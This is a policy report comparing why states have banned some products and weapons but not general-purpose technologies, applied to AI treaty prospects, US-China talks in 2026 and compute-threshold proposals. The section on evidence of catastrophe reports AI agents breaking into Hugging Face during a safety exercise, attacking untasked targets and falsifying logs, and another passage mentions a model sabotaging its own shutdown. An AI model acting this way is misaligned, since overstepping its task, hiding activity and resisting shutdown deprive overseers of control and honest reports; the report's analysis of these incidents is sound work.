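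The chair, Julio Cordano, has since published an informal text. A campaigner quoted in Packaging Insights' *New UN Global Plastics Treaty document omits accountability mechanisms, NGO warns* says that it removes references to production or puts them in brackets, which mark wording that is not agreed. Heads of delegation met privately in Bangkok in late September 2026 to look for common ground (Anews, *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty*, 2026), but there was still no agreement in late November (Jendrischik, *Plastikabkommen*, 2026). Cordano sees a deal as possible at the next formal round, in March 2027 (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026).

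### What the successful bans had in common

The successful bans suggest that four conditions help: a product that officials can identify, few producers, a workable substitute and harm that scientists can measure. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* gives a similar explanation for the ozone treaty, adding that for most countries the benefits outweighed the costs. A list drawn only from successes may include conditions that made no difference, so the table also shows whether the failures met them.

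| Case | Identifiable product | Few producers | Substitute | Measurable harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Known, but not ready for most uses | Yes | Worldwide ban |
| Leaded petrol | Yes | Yes, of the additive | Yes | Yes | Ended mostly by national laws |
| PCBs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Production ended, disposal unfinished |
| Mercury in products | Yes | No | Yes, for most uses | Yes | Bans with end dates |
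| Mercury in gold mining | Yes | Few suppliers, millions of users | Yes, but hard to introduce | Yes | Promise to reduce |
| Chrysotile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after long delays | Listing blocked |
| Plastics | No, a large family of materials | Partly | For some uses | Partly | No treaty so far |

The four conditions together are not enough, because chrysotile meets them all and international control of it still failed. One difference is who could sell the substitute. Barrett notes that CFC manufacturers were the companies best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market for the one it closed, whereas an asbestos mine has nothing else to sell. Makers of the lead additive were in much the same position as the mines, but importing countries could ban leaded petrol without their consent, as many have done with asbestos. The Rotterdam Convention gives the governments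 of asbestos producers a veto, while the Montreal Protocol lets a two-thirds majority that includes both richer and poorer countries tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers.

The number of producers seems to matter less than the list implies. Governments banned mercury thermometers and batteries even though many companies made them. Plastics production is fairly concentrated. A 2021 study by the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, traced more than half of the world's single-use plastic waste to 20 companies. The lack of a general substitute is a bigger obstacle. Paper can replace some packaging, but no other material can replace plastic in all its uses in cars, hospitals and electrical insulation. A production limit would also reduce demand for oil and gas, which some governments depend on for much of their income.

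These cases show that governments can make a pervasive industry stop using an ingredient, sometimes before a replacement is ready. But each industry kept its core function. People still had refrigerators after the CFC ban, cars ran on unleaded petrol and power companies filled transformers with other fluids. States seldom have such a replacement for a powerful military technology. Of these proposals, the cap on plastics production comes closest to limiting an industry's total output, and governments have not agreed to it.

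## Why generality makes restriction hard: the explanations compared

Governments have banned weapons and products made with general-purpose technologies, but the major powers have never jointly limited the development or possession of such a technology. Political scientists have several explanations for this, and each implies something different about future agreements. If the obstacle is the difficulty of inspection, better instruments might remove it, but they would make no difference if states have nothing to gain from restraint.

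### Distinguishability and integration

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give the most detailed explanation. They point out that nearly every weapon has a civilian counterpart, so calling a technology dual-use explains little about whether states can control it. That depends on how the technology is dual-use, which they describe with two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on

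- physical features, such as a warship's guns and armour;
- whether the military version needs different equipment to develop and build;
- where and how armed forces deploy it;
- how quickly a state could convert the civilian version.

Integration is how widely and deeply armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Vaynman and Volpe adapted the concept from economists' work on general-purpose technologies, and they score military and civilian integration separately. Armies use artillery widely, for example, but civilians use it for little except setting off avalanches. The whole economy uses chemistry, while only a few specialised military units handle chemical weapons.

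States need more inspection to catch cheating when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, and each inspection exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is used throughout a country's military and economy. Suppose two rivals ban armed drones but allow all others. Inspectors would have to enter civilian drone factories, where they could also learn how the other side's unarmed military drones work, how many it could build in a war, and which designs are worth copying. A government could keep inspectors out of most of the building, but then they couldn't rule out a hidden production line.

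| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles (long-range missiles after 1970) | Possible with limited monitoring (warships) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Possible with intrusive inspection (nuclear material) | Almost no acceptable agreement (anti-satellite weapons) |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". General-purpose technologies are highly integrated in the economy almost by definition, but their military versions are not always hard to distinguish from civilian ones.

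### The test on 24 technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe tried to list every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, and checked the list against arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. They found 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, which gave 29 episodes to compare.

Only two episodes, satellites until 1970 and long-range rockets after 1970, combined easy distinction with low integration, and both led to agreements. Six others involved technologies that were hard to distinguish but had narrow military uses. Of these six, states reached agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, but not on early firearms, hypersonic vehicles or long-range rockets before 1970.

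The largest group, with 16 episodes, involved technologies that were easy to distinguish and highly integrated, and states agreed to some limits in many of these episodes. In eight, they relied entirely on their own intelligence services to check compliance. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, but provided for no inspectors. Intelligence services could follow construction because battleships needed heavy guns and armour that merchant ships did not have. A ship's tonnage was harder to judge, and Japan and Italy later built cruisers well over the agreed 10,000 tons.

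Five episodes fell in the dead zone: motor vehicles, cyber weapons, recent drones, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement reached in any of them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

Anti-satellite weapons are the best-documented failure. The superpowers discussed limiting them in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon. The Americans refused, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could expose sensitive information about other American space systems.

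Poor relations cannot fully explain this failure. The first talks stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the two governments had signed SALT II, a missile treaty, that June. But the United States also wanted anti-satellite weapons and tested one in 1985. Officials who don't want an agreement can always say it would be impossible to verify, so their statements are not conclusive evidence of what prevented one.

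The results also depend on how researchers classify each case, and reclassifying even one can change them. None of Vaynman and Volpe's hard-to-distinguish episodes concerns aircraft, yet the governments at Geneva in the early 1930s feared that airliners would be turned into bombers. That fear would put interwar aviation in the dead zone. Moving it there would strengthen Vaynman and Volpe's theory, since the talks failed.

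### Why arms control is rare for any technology

The conflict between inspection and secrecy also affects weapons with few civilian uses. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states spent $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016 when rivals could keep the same balance of power at lower cost by agreeing to limits. The usual answer is that states fear secret cheating, but they argue that a state could remove its rival's fear by giving it enough access, so an explanation must show why states refuse to do this.

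In their model, state B may arm in secret while state A monitors it. In each period B's effort costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it does not succeed, A detects it with probability τ. *G* is what B gains by arming successfully compared with being punished, and *S* is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most A can offer B for keeping the agreement. If the periods are short enough to ignore discounting, B does not cheat when

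[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Suppose λ is 0.1, *k* is 1, *S* is 10 and *G* is 60. The right side is then 5, and A needs at least a 44 per cent chance of detecting B's effort. If *G* rises to 90, A needs 78 per cent.

But inspection also has an upper limit. If inspection reveals too much about B's defences, A would do better to attack or outbuild B than to keep the agreement, so B will not allow it. If that limit is at 60 per cent, the states can reach an agreement when *G* is 60 but not when it is 90. Without the limit, some agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting cheating was. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

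They find this trade-off in three very different settings. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits without inspections. The third setting is the Cold War, when most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. Together these rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

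If states seldom agree to limit weapons of any kind, the historical lack of limits on general-purpose technologies may have little to do with their generality.

### The low-benefit explanation

Vaynman and Volpe's list also leaves out most of the technologies the sceptics' claim is about. They excluded communications equipment, manufacturing methods, components such as microprocessors, and technologies such as electricity that improve weapons but are not weapons themselves. Their results are therefore direct evidence about technologies such as drones and battleships, but only indirect evidence about electricity or computing.

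Vaynman and Volpe had a reasonable motive for the exclusions. Most of the excluded technologies would count as highly integrated and hard to distinguish, and no agreement limits them, so including them would have made the theory look more successful than it is. They acknowledge a simpler reason for the lack of agreements in these cases, which is that states would have gained little from mutual restraint.

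This low-benefit explanation could fully account for the absence of limits on such technologies. An arms agreement makes sense only if both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual competition. Suppose two states would each get a payoff of 5 if both electrified and 3 if neither did. Neither would want a ban, even if inspection were free and perfect and revealed no secrets. Armies used electricity for telephones and searchlights, but giving it up would also have deprived both countries of electric lighting and many of their factories, without removing any particular danger.

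The low benefit of a cap on electricity seems by far the most likely reason that no one proposed one, though the lack of a proposal does not prove that the benefit was low. A government that feared its rival's power stations would probably have complained about them, as both superpowers did about each other's spacecraft.

### Military value and substitutes

A state may refuse to give up a technology its armed forces cannot replace, even when restraint would reduce a danger. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

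They explain each apparent exception separately. Most of the powers that gave up biological weapons in 1972 had nuclear weapons, which were a better deterrent, and British analysts thought germ weapons had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit, which neither superpower thought very useful. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences that did not yet work well, and the United States left the treaty once those defences looked more promising. Smaller states have given up nuclear weapons, but many relied on a stronger ally's protection instead.

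Lamberth and Scharre reach a similar conclusion by comparing a weapon's military value with how horrible people think it is. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, yet only gas is banned for all states, because nuclear weapons are more valuable to the states that have them.

The Washington Naval Treaty is the hardest case for Emery-Xu and colleagues. In 1922 most admirals regarded the battleship as the main measure of sea power, but the five leading navies agreed to limit the number and size of their battleships. One could answer that cruisers, submarines and aircraft, which navies did build more of, were partial substitutes. But almost any weapon has a partial substitute, so this answer makes their claim very hard to disprove.

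Emery-Xu and colleagues also understate how much inspection great powers have accepted. Their appendix, which lists about forty arms control treaties, describes START I, New START and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe as relying on each side's own intelligence, but all three also provided for on-site inspections. This makes their broader pessimism about inspection less convincing, though it doesn't refute the claim about substitutes, since these treaties limited numbers of existing weapons rather than development.

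If the substitute explanation is right, a general-purpose technology that mattered greatly in war would be almost impossible to restrict as a whole, because such technologies, as Bekar and colleagues define them, have no close substitutes. Particular applications would be easier to restrict, because armies can often replace one application with another.

### Slow effects and invisible harms

A government also has to know what it is giving up. Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue in *Engines of power* that general-purpose technologies change warfare broadly, after a delay and partly indirectly. Electricity improved communications, transport, fortifications and weapon controls, and it made the factories that supplied armies more productive. These changes took decades to spread. Nuclear fission, by contrast, had one main military application.

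Ding and Dafoe write about military power, not treaties, but their account suggests two obstacles to agreement. First, early negotiators would not know which uses to limit, and by the time these were clear, much of the economy would depend on the technology. Second, the leading states might have the most to lose from limits, because armies benefit more when they can draw on a strong civilian industry. Russia kept pace with Britain in submarines and used electronic countermeasures in battle as early as 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to match Britain's wider use of electricity.

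Uncertainty can also help negotiators. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state unsure whether it will win a technological race has reason to favour limits that protect the loser. Slow and unpredictable effects could therefore make early agreement easier, provided governments already saw something worth preventing.

Erin Dumbacher argued in a piece for Perry World House that states may not agree to restrict information technologies because the harms are hard to see. This fits cyber weapons and automation, but her table of physical technologies includes autonomous weapons, which have only a non-binding declaration. Anti-satellite weapons also cause obvious physical damage, and the superpowers still failed to ban them.

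### Which cases separate the explanations

Many cases fit several explanations. Cyber weapons, for example, are hard to inspect, valuable to spies and invisible to most of the public, so the lack of a treaty does little to show which obstacle matters most. The comparisons in the table are more useful.

| Explanation | What would make agreement more likely | Case that supports it | Case that fits badly |
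|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection is inadequate or too revealing | Ways to check that expose fewer secrets | Missile limits, which failed in 1964 and succeeded in 1972 | Biological weapons, banned without inspectors |
| Restraint brings little benefit | A danger that both sides want to remove | Electricity | Anti-satellite weapons |
| No military substitute | Another way to do the same job | Biological weapons | Battleships in 1922 |
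| Effects are slow and hard to foresee | Early evidence of what the technology can do in war | Electricity | Aircraft, feared early but not limited |
| Harms are hard to see | A visible disaster | Cyber weapons | Anti-satellite weapons |

The Biological Weapons Convention is especially informative because the inspection and substitute explanations make different predictions about it. If inspection were decisive, the major powers would have been unlikely to sign a treaty they could not verify. They did sign, probably because they thought they could do without the weapons. Vaynman and Volpe count the treaty as support for their explanation because its lack of verification left it badly flawed. That explains why the treaty worked poorly, but not why states wanted it.

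The missile talks are better evidence for the inspection theory, since the same two governments first failed and then succeeded in limiting the same technology. In 1964 military and civilian rockets used similar boosters and launch pads. The Americans wanted to inspect both kinds of site, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in hardened silos, civilian launchers had grown larger, and the Americans no longer asked for inspections. But the Soviet Union had also caught up in numbers of missiles, and Coe and Vaynman use the same two negotiations to show the effect of better intelligence.

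Another explanation is political. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. This could explain why they negotiated so much in the 1970s, but it does less to explain why they signed a missile treaty in 1979 and could not agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons that year.

The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that wide civilian use alone does not prevent a technology from being controlled, since inspections of chemical plants put few military secrets at risk. Control is harder when a technology is pervasive in both the economy and the armed forces.

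### What a handful of cases can establish

The survey of nine technologies earlier in this report found none whose development or possession the major powers had jointly limited. That sounds like a strong pattern, but a simple calculation shows how weak it is. If each technology had an independent 20 per cent chance of coming under such a limit, all nine would still escape 13 per cent of the time (0.8⁹). With no successes in *n* cases, the highest chance of success that a standard 95 per cent test cannot exclude is

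1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of the nine technologies was successfully restricted, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the success rate is about 28 per cent. The limit rises to 63 per cent for the three technologies on the economists' shortest list, and to 95 per cent for aviation alone, the one serious attempt among the nine. The Geneva failure by itself is therefore consistent with almost any success rate.

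Even these figures are too generous, because they are calculated as if the technologies were independent draws from a larger group. The same few governments made most of the decisions, and the selection effect may have removed some successes from the list. Vaynman and Volpe's 29 episodes are not fully independent either, since the 1990 treaty on conventional forces supplies evidence for aircraft, armoured vehicles and artillery at once. The two researchers also knew how each negotiation had ended when they judged how distinguishable its technology was.

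Internal documents from the negotiations are better evidence than the count. They show that officials worried about inspecting spacecraft and about what inspectors would see, so it is reasonable to expect the same worries about other technologies with the same properties. They cannot show how often a strong enough reason for restraint would overcome those worries, because there have been so few cases.

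Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and armed forces will use AI for many purposes. They suggest that states try to limit harmful behaviour instead of capabilities, since other governments can observe the effects of an attack without inspecting the system behind it. But under this approach, governments can respond only after the damage is done.

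## Whether the danger of AI changes what states will accept

States had little to gain from a joint limit on electricity, which is probably why nobody proposed one. AI may be different, because many researchers and some of the companies that build it think it could cause a catastrophe that crosses borders. Sceptics answer that this danger does not remove the other obstacles to agreement and may make governments race harder.

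### The sceptic's argument

The most defensible version of the argument has four steps:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. The major powers have never jointly limited the development or possession of a general-purpose technology.
3. The causes of that pattern still operate.
4. So the major powers will not jointly limit AI.

Horowitz and Kahn wrote in AI Frontiers that AI is "a general-purpose technology" and "not a weapon at all." They argue that even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually, as engines and aircraft carriers did. Treaty negotiators would therefore have no obvious line to draw between having the technology and not having it. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting lead, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

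Dodge and Hochberg made their "category error" charge in July 2026 on the grounds that AI is "a general-purpose enabling capability". The same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". They also expect that China would sign a treaty and cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to its terms. They put the chance that any treaty would limit advanced work in autocracies at "essentially zero".

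Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further and question whether AI needs exceptional treatment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as an important technology comparable to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to arrive over decades because organisations are slow to change how they work, giving societies time to adapt. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, so they would rely more on defences elsewhere, such as email filters. They oppose limiting who may build powerful models because they think this would concentrate power and make society more fragile. They mainly argue against such restrictions, whereas the sceptic predicts that states will not adopt them.

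### The reply

People who think AI can be an exception need a different set of premises:

1. States left earlier general-purpose technologies alone mainly because the harms were local and bearable, so mutual restraint offered little benefit.
2. AI could do harm that is neither local nor bearable.
3. Governments that recognise such a danger may prefer mutual restraint to competition.
4. So the main cause of the historical pattern is absent, and the pattern is a poor guide to AI.

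This conclusion is more modest than the sceptic's, because it does not predict that states will reach an agreement.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, defends the second premise in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that competition already makes AI companies cut corners on safety, and that as the technology advances, the consequences will grow from faulty consumer products to catastrophic security failures. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes a similar view in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying AI's risks was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are capable enough that the risks are urgent and researchers can learn how to reduce them by studying these models.

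Aviation is a problem for the reply's first premise. People in the early 1930s did not think the bombing they feared would be bearable, yet the Geneva talks on limiting aircraft still failed.

The reply also removes only one obstacle to agreement. Even if AI frightened every government equally, inspectors could still expose military and commercial secrets, and armed forces might still have no substitute for AI. But the sceptic cannot assume that these obstacles would prevent agreement, because states never had a strong reason to try to overcome them for electricity or railways.

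### Evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe

More than a hundred experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the broadest review of the evidence, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It notes that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It found that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant ways. It also reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely such an escape is.

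The developers' findings are mostly precautionary. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with such weapons. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT Agent that July. These decisions show the companies took the risk seriously, but a developer may be unable to rule out a danger because its tests are weak. An attacker also needs laboratory skill and materials, which a model cannot supply.

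The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. Dodge and Hochberg recount that in April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that was 27 years old. Anthropic withheld the model from general release. These were the company's own claims about its product, but *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that officials in both Washington and Beijing were alarmed.

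In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. Amodei adds that they attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, and that some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the exercise's scoring system worked.

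This is better evidence about loss of control than a laboratory test, because the target was real. But nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This assumes that safeguards and defences would not improve much in the meantime. The world economy could bear even losses on that scale, so the reply's second premise also depends on his claim that the potential damage would keep growing.

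Faster progress could make that growth more likely. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports a METR finding from November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. However, faster improvement does not show that the resulting models would be hard to control.

On this evidence, a catastrophe is plausible enough for governments to plan for, but nobody has a reliable estimate of its probability. Governments have often acted on less evidence. In 1987, for example, negotiators agreed on the first cuts in CFCs before scientists had attributed the Antarctic ozone losses to them.

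### When danger leads to a race

Danger can make restraint more attractive, but so can a large prize make racing more attractive. Suppose a disaster would cost each of two states 100. Its probability is 10 per cent if both race, 7 per cent if only one does and 2 per cent if both slow down. A state that races alone also gains *g* from its lead, and the other loses the same amount. The expected payoffs, with A's first, are:

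| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | −2, −2 | −7 − *g*, −7 + *g* |
| **A races** | −7 + *g*, −7 − *g* | −10, −10 |

If *g* is below 3, each state does best to slow down, whatever the other does. If *g* is between 3 and 5, each wants to slow down only if the other does too, so they have a coordination problem. If *g* is above 5, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. This is a collaboration problem, and restraint then depends on how soon each could detect and respond to cheating.

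If the loss from the disaster were 200 instead of 100, the two limits would double to 6 and 10. But the prize may double as well, since the abilities that make AI dangerous also make it valuable. In that case the states face the same kind of problem, with larger possible gains and losses.

Disagreement about the risk can also prevent restraint. Suppose *g* is 4, and B's leaders think the true probabilities are a tenth of those in the example. They will race whatever A does, and A will then race too. Something like this may have happened in 2024, when American officials met a Chinese delegation in Switzerland. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that China naturally saw American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap".

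In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only when each side is confident the other is constrained too. She thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide this confidence without trust. In the example, such brakes would help even when *g* is above 5, provided neither state could evade them.

Some sceptics accept the danger and conclude that their own country should go faster. Dodge and Hochberg cite tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown, and write that AI systems are developing "a mind of their own". Yet they want the United States to advance as quickly as possible, because they expect rivals to turn AI into a weapon regardless. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, gives a different reason for speed. She thinks states are most likely to miscalculate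 during a long period of uncertainty about who is ahead, so a faster and more transparent race could be safer.

James Fearon, in the same volume, suggests that states racing to lead in AI may gain less from winning than they believe. He argues that even a state with a huge lead could not reliably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons or block a nuclear attack, and so could not safely invade. He thinks the greater danger is that AI could help small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction, which threatens all the major powers. If leaders accepted both points, they would have more reason to cooperate. But Karl Mueller points out in his chapter that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, even when they are wrong.

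### Promises and binding rules in 2026

The main steps by governments and companies in 2026 differed greatly in legal force.

| Date | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| May | The United States and China agree to start a dialogue on AI | An agreement to talk |
| September | They agree to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents | A political promise |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign a White House accord on safety checks | Voluntary |
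| 16 November | The United States restricts remote access to advanced chips | Binding under US law, with no international agreement |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi reportedly agree to keep humans involved in military decisions | An understanding missing from any written statement |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a waiting period and delays its next model | Voluntary measures by one company |

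None of these steps counts as international control, because none is a binding agreement between states. The only step with legal force over AI technology denies that technology to a rival.

### What the companies have promised

Amodei's September essay proposed slowing AI development without halting it, a plan that took its name from "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter the essay linked to. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators that access. The essay called for coordination with China, but Amodei warned of secret non-compliance, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*.

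At the end of September, President Donald Trump signed the White House accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the text reads, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But the accord creates no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also sets no limit on how capable a model may be or how fast a company may build one.

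In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then asked for legislation but called a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he described the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

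The delay is some evidence that fear of catastrophe can make a leading company slow down, since Anthropic gave up time in a competitive market. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic had also just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, so investors were watching how it handled risk. OpenAI's leaders responded the same day by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

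Critics consider the measures far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach the level he fears. At 14 days each, the waiting periods would add only 84 days. Anthropic tries to lead the field so that others will copy its safety practices, but the blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that its lead also encourages them to race.

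### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Fear of AI changed how the US and China dealt with each other. Sullivan said the incoming Trump administration had shown little interest in continuing his talks, but this changed after Mythos appeared. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The two countries could pursue that goal without limiting themselves, much as nuclear-armed states promised to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while keeping their own.

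By September, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would qualify, or what the two sides would share. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents.

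Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement.

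Bessent's wording also left the scope unclear. In the interview quoted by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The first phrase could cover a system that shoots down incoming missiles within seconds, but the second might not. Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

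Competition continued alongside these talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted the use of advanced chips through overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. China threatened countermeasures, and the summit produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said keeping America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump said AI needed careful oversight, but he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would stifle the technology.

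American voters may be more willing to accept limits. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for Congress to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. But a voter who wants slower progress at home may not accept a treaty that lets foreign inspectors into American companies.

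The sceptic can point out that even after the Hugging Face break-in, the United States and China agreed only to talk and share warnings. Supporters of the reply can answer that by the end of November, less than five months had passed since the break-in. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow took eight months to agree on a hotline and signed the partial nuclear test ban less than two months later. But they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, whereas the United States and China have announced a dialogue about AI's risks and no negotiation over limits.

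## Whether the dangerous part of AI can be separated from its general use

Some supporters of an AI treaty would restrict only the training of frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, and leave everyone free to use other AI. States would not have to give up a general-purpose technology, so the historical pattern would matter less. The plan depends on the danger coming mainly from a few large training runs.

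Some of the danger already comes from AI systems that a limit on the largest models would not affect. Emery‑Xu and colleagues describe how Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, used one such system to search for toxic molecules and within hours had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Supporters of limits on the largest models worry more about a future general model that could escape human control.

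### A limit on computation

Most of these proposals use a compute threshold, which limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. A developer can estimate that number before training, but nobody can reliably predict at that stage what the model will be able to do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that tests of a finished model can miss dangers the testers didn't think of.

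The European Union already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent way to check them. Rival states would want a more reliable way to verify training compute.

States would also have to agree on the number of computing operations at which a ban begins. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which set this threshold. One sets it at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷, so the highest is a thousand times the lowest.

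### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these rules:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
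| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. But the ban would cover even new models no larger than some already on the market, so "ordinary AI" would mean roughly the AI that existed when the agreement began.

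Within 120 days, each country would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely for permitted work. Inspectors would watch the facilities continuously, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some computations to check the operators' declarations. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

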